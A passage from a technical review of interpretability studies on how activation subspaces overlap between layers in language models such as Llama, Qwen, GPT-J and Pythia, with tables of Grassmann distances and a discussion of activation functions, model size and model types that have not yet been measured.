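| Llama-3.1 70B | 38–79 | 48% | 1180 / 8192 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16–31 | 50% | 1250 / 4096 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16–31 | 50% | 1245 / 4096 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50–63 | 78% | 1221 / 5120 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22–28 | 79% | 1292 / 3584 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32–36 | 89% | 1537 / 2048 | 0.75 |

The shared subspace starts halfway through the Llama models but only in the last quarter of the Qwen models. Size does not explain the difference, since the subspace starts much later in Qwen2.5 32B than in either 8B Llama model. The starting point also depends on what researchers measure. Lombardo and colleagues compared readout subspaces in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, and these levelled off after only about a fifth of the depth, on average.

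The patterns matched almost perfectly across the selected layers, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because canonical correlation can match almost any two layers when the models have more dimensions (2,048 to 8,192) than the list has objects (1,854). Xu and colleagues limited this problem by adding a small penalty to the fit. They also checked the number of shared dimensions by shuffling the objects separately at each layer, and found that more than a thousand dimensions matched better before shuffling than after.

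The directions that carry these patterns changed gradually across layers, with more overlap between adjacent layers than between distant ones. For Qwen2.5 3B the overlap means little, because any two subspaces of 1,537 dimensions in a space of 2,048 must share at least 1,026. When Xu and colleagues used subspaces to alter that model's answers, random ones of the same size often did as well as the fitted one, or better.

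Xu and colleagues also compared subspaces at the same layer after changing the examples in the prompt. The overlap rose as the number of examples grew from 1 to 24, then levelled off, and was higher in larger models. The task and the list of objects stayed the same, so this is closer to comparing two similar texts than two different kinds of text, such as a cookbook and code. Before moving information from one prompt to another, they fitted a rotation between the two subspaces rather than treating them as interchangeable.

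Agreement also depended on the number of dimensions. In Llama-3.1 70B, subspaces of 64 to 1,024 dimensions gave results similar to those at the chosen 1,180, but at 2,048 the agreement between layers and between prompts fell markedly. The weaker directions therefore seem to depend more on the prompt. If the same is true of running text, comparing texts at k = 32 would make them look more alike than they are.

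### Distances in 31 models

Jiang and colleagues studied far more models, but their numbers are hard to convert into overlaps. They tested 25 embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search or classification, and six base language models, including Mistral 7B and Gemma 2. Thirteen of the embedding models are encoders, in which each token's representation can depend on later tokens as well as earlier ones. The other 12 are built on GPT-style decoders. The inputs came from 30 tasks in a standard embedding benchmark.

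The table gives the average Grassmann distances between neighbouring layers, with one pooled vector for each example:

| Models | Classification | Retrieval | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder embedding models | 12.3 | 12.7 | 11.9 |
| Decoder embedding models | 11.9 | 12.6 | 12.3 |
| Base language models | 7.7 | 8.0 | 8.9 |

The subspaces of base language models appear to turn about a third less per layer than those of the encoders, but this difference could come from the number of dimensions, r. The distance grows with r even when the typical angle stays the same, and the 95 percent rule that Jiang and colleagues use can give a different r for each model and task. If r were 900 for the encoders and 400 for the base models, a distance of 12 for the encoders and 8 for the base models would both correspond to a typical angle of 0.4 radians, or 23 degrees.

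Once r is known, a Grassmann distance D determines the mean cosine quite closely. The mean cosine is lowest when all r angles are equal, and highest when every angle is either 0 or 90 degrees. It must therefore lie between

cos(D / √r) and 1 − 4D² / (π² r)

| Dimensions (r) | Mean cosine if D = 8 | Mean cosine if D = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70–0.74 | 0.36–0.42 |
| 400 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.83–0.85 |
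| 1000 | 0.97 | 0.93–0.94 |

A distance of 8 could therefore mean an overlap like GPT-J's or a much lower one. (The conversion applies to a single pair of layers, so using it on averages gives only a rough idea.)

The differences between tasks have the same problem. For base models, the largest average is 15 percent above the smallest, and a 33 percent difference in r would produce that gap even if the angles were the same. Depth also matters, since the change from one layer to the next can be smaller in deeper models.

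Two other results from Jiang and colleagues are more useful here because they compare early and late layers within a model. The first is the number of nearest neighbours an example keeps from one layer to the next, divided by the number of distinct neighbours it has across the two layers. This share was higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third, by 0.12 in base models, 0.14 in decoder embedding models and only 0.015 in encoders. Neighbours thus seem to become more stable with depth in GPT-style models in a way that they do not in encoders, which fits the rise in subspace overlap in GPT-J. However, neighbours can stay the same while the subspace rotates, so this share does not measure subspace overlap.

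The other result is that the curvature of the subspace's path through the layers peaked at 56 percent of depth in encoders, 78 percent in base models and 89 percent in decoder embedding models. High curvature can come from small steps as well as from sharp turns. If the path makes a right-angled turn between two steps of length s, the curvature that Jiang and colleagues calculate is √2/s, so halving the steps doubles it. The late peak in GPT-style models is therefore compatible with subspaces that barely move in the later layers.

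### Activation functions

Thomas's evidence comes from GPT-J, an older kind of model whose feed-forward layers use GELU, which applies a fixed nonlinear function to each hidden unit. Llama and Qwen models use SwiGLU, which computes two values for each unit and multiplies one by a nonlinear function of the other.

*Common Origins, Divergent Destinations*, an ICML 2026 paper, follows six models from four families through training. Early in training, adjacent layers aligned the dominant directions of their feed-forward weights, starting at the output and spreading back towards the input. The alignment lasted in the GELU models, Pythia and BLOOM, but gradually disappeared in the SwiGLU models, OLMo-2 and TinyLlama. The paper attributes the difference to the activation function. These families also differ in their training data and normalisation, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. Training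 two models that differ only in activation function could show whether it is responsible.

Activations can overlap across layers even when the weights are not aligned. Xu and colleagues found high overlap in the later layers of Llama and Qwen, which use SwiGLU, where overlap should be low if subspace coherence required aligned weights. Residual addition would explain the high overlap. Alignment could still raise overlap somewhat in GELU models, in which case GPT-J would have higher values than a comparable SwiGLU model.

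### Model size

Size may change what the strongest directions do in late layers. In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, Weilun Xu studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. At intermediate layers, the distances between a layer's vectors matched the distances within the model's readout directions much better than those within random subspaces of the same size.

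Pythia models with a width of 1024 or less gradually lost this match in their late layers during training, even as their predictions kept improving. Models with a width of 2048 or more kept it. Depth probably doesn't explain the difference, because the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model kept the match with 16 layers, while the 410-million-parameter model lost it with 24.

Weilun Xu traced the loss of the match to a few dominant directions that had moved away from the readout. Removing them restored the match, so the information useful for prediction was still present but masked by stronger variation. Judging by width, the smallest GPT-2 would lose the match and GPT-J would keep it.

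Small models may still have high overlap between layers. Their dominant directions move during training, but neighbouring layers may share them in the finished model. The same overlap could mean different things in small and large models, though. In a small model, the directions that late layers share may include several that have little to do with the next token, while in a large model the strongest directions may be more closely related to the prediction.

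### Models without a direct measurement

These studies report overlaps between neighbouring layers' activation subspaces on running text only for GPT-J 6B. For GPT-2 and OPT they report only indirect measurements, and OPT's first layer already looks quite different from GPT-J's. The evidence for Llama and Qwen models, up to 70 billion parameters, comes from the prompt experiments. In Gemma 2 2B, the dense latents fall into early, middle and late groups. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also found these groups when they included less active latents, though the similarity between layers was lower.

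None of the studies measured the overlap in these kinds of model:

- **Mixture-of-experts models** send each token to a few of many feed-forward networks. Tokens in the same text therefore receive updates from different weights, which could spread the activations over more directions. Thomas names Mixtral 8x22B, a model of this kind, as a case to test, along with Llama-3 70B.
- **State-space models** replace attention with a running summary of the text. They usually still add each layer's output to a residual stream, so if addition is the main cause, they should show high overlap too.
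- **Models with several residual streams**, such as DeepSeek-V4, lack the single running sum on which the comparison relies.
- **Instruction-tuned models** start from a base model and receive further training, which may turn their subspaces.

*One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compares translation models fine-tuned separately for different language pairs. The models used largely the same neurons, but their dominant directions in the upper layers had diverged considerably. Fine-tuning may still have left the overlap between neighbouring layers within each model unchanged, because those layers could have rotated together.

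Filling these gaps would take little compute for models with a single residual stream. Collecting the activations and computing the 28 decompositions for GPT-J took Thomas about 30 seconds on one GPU.
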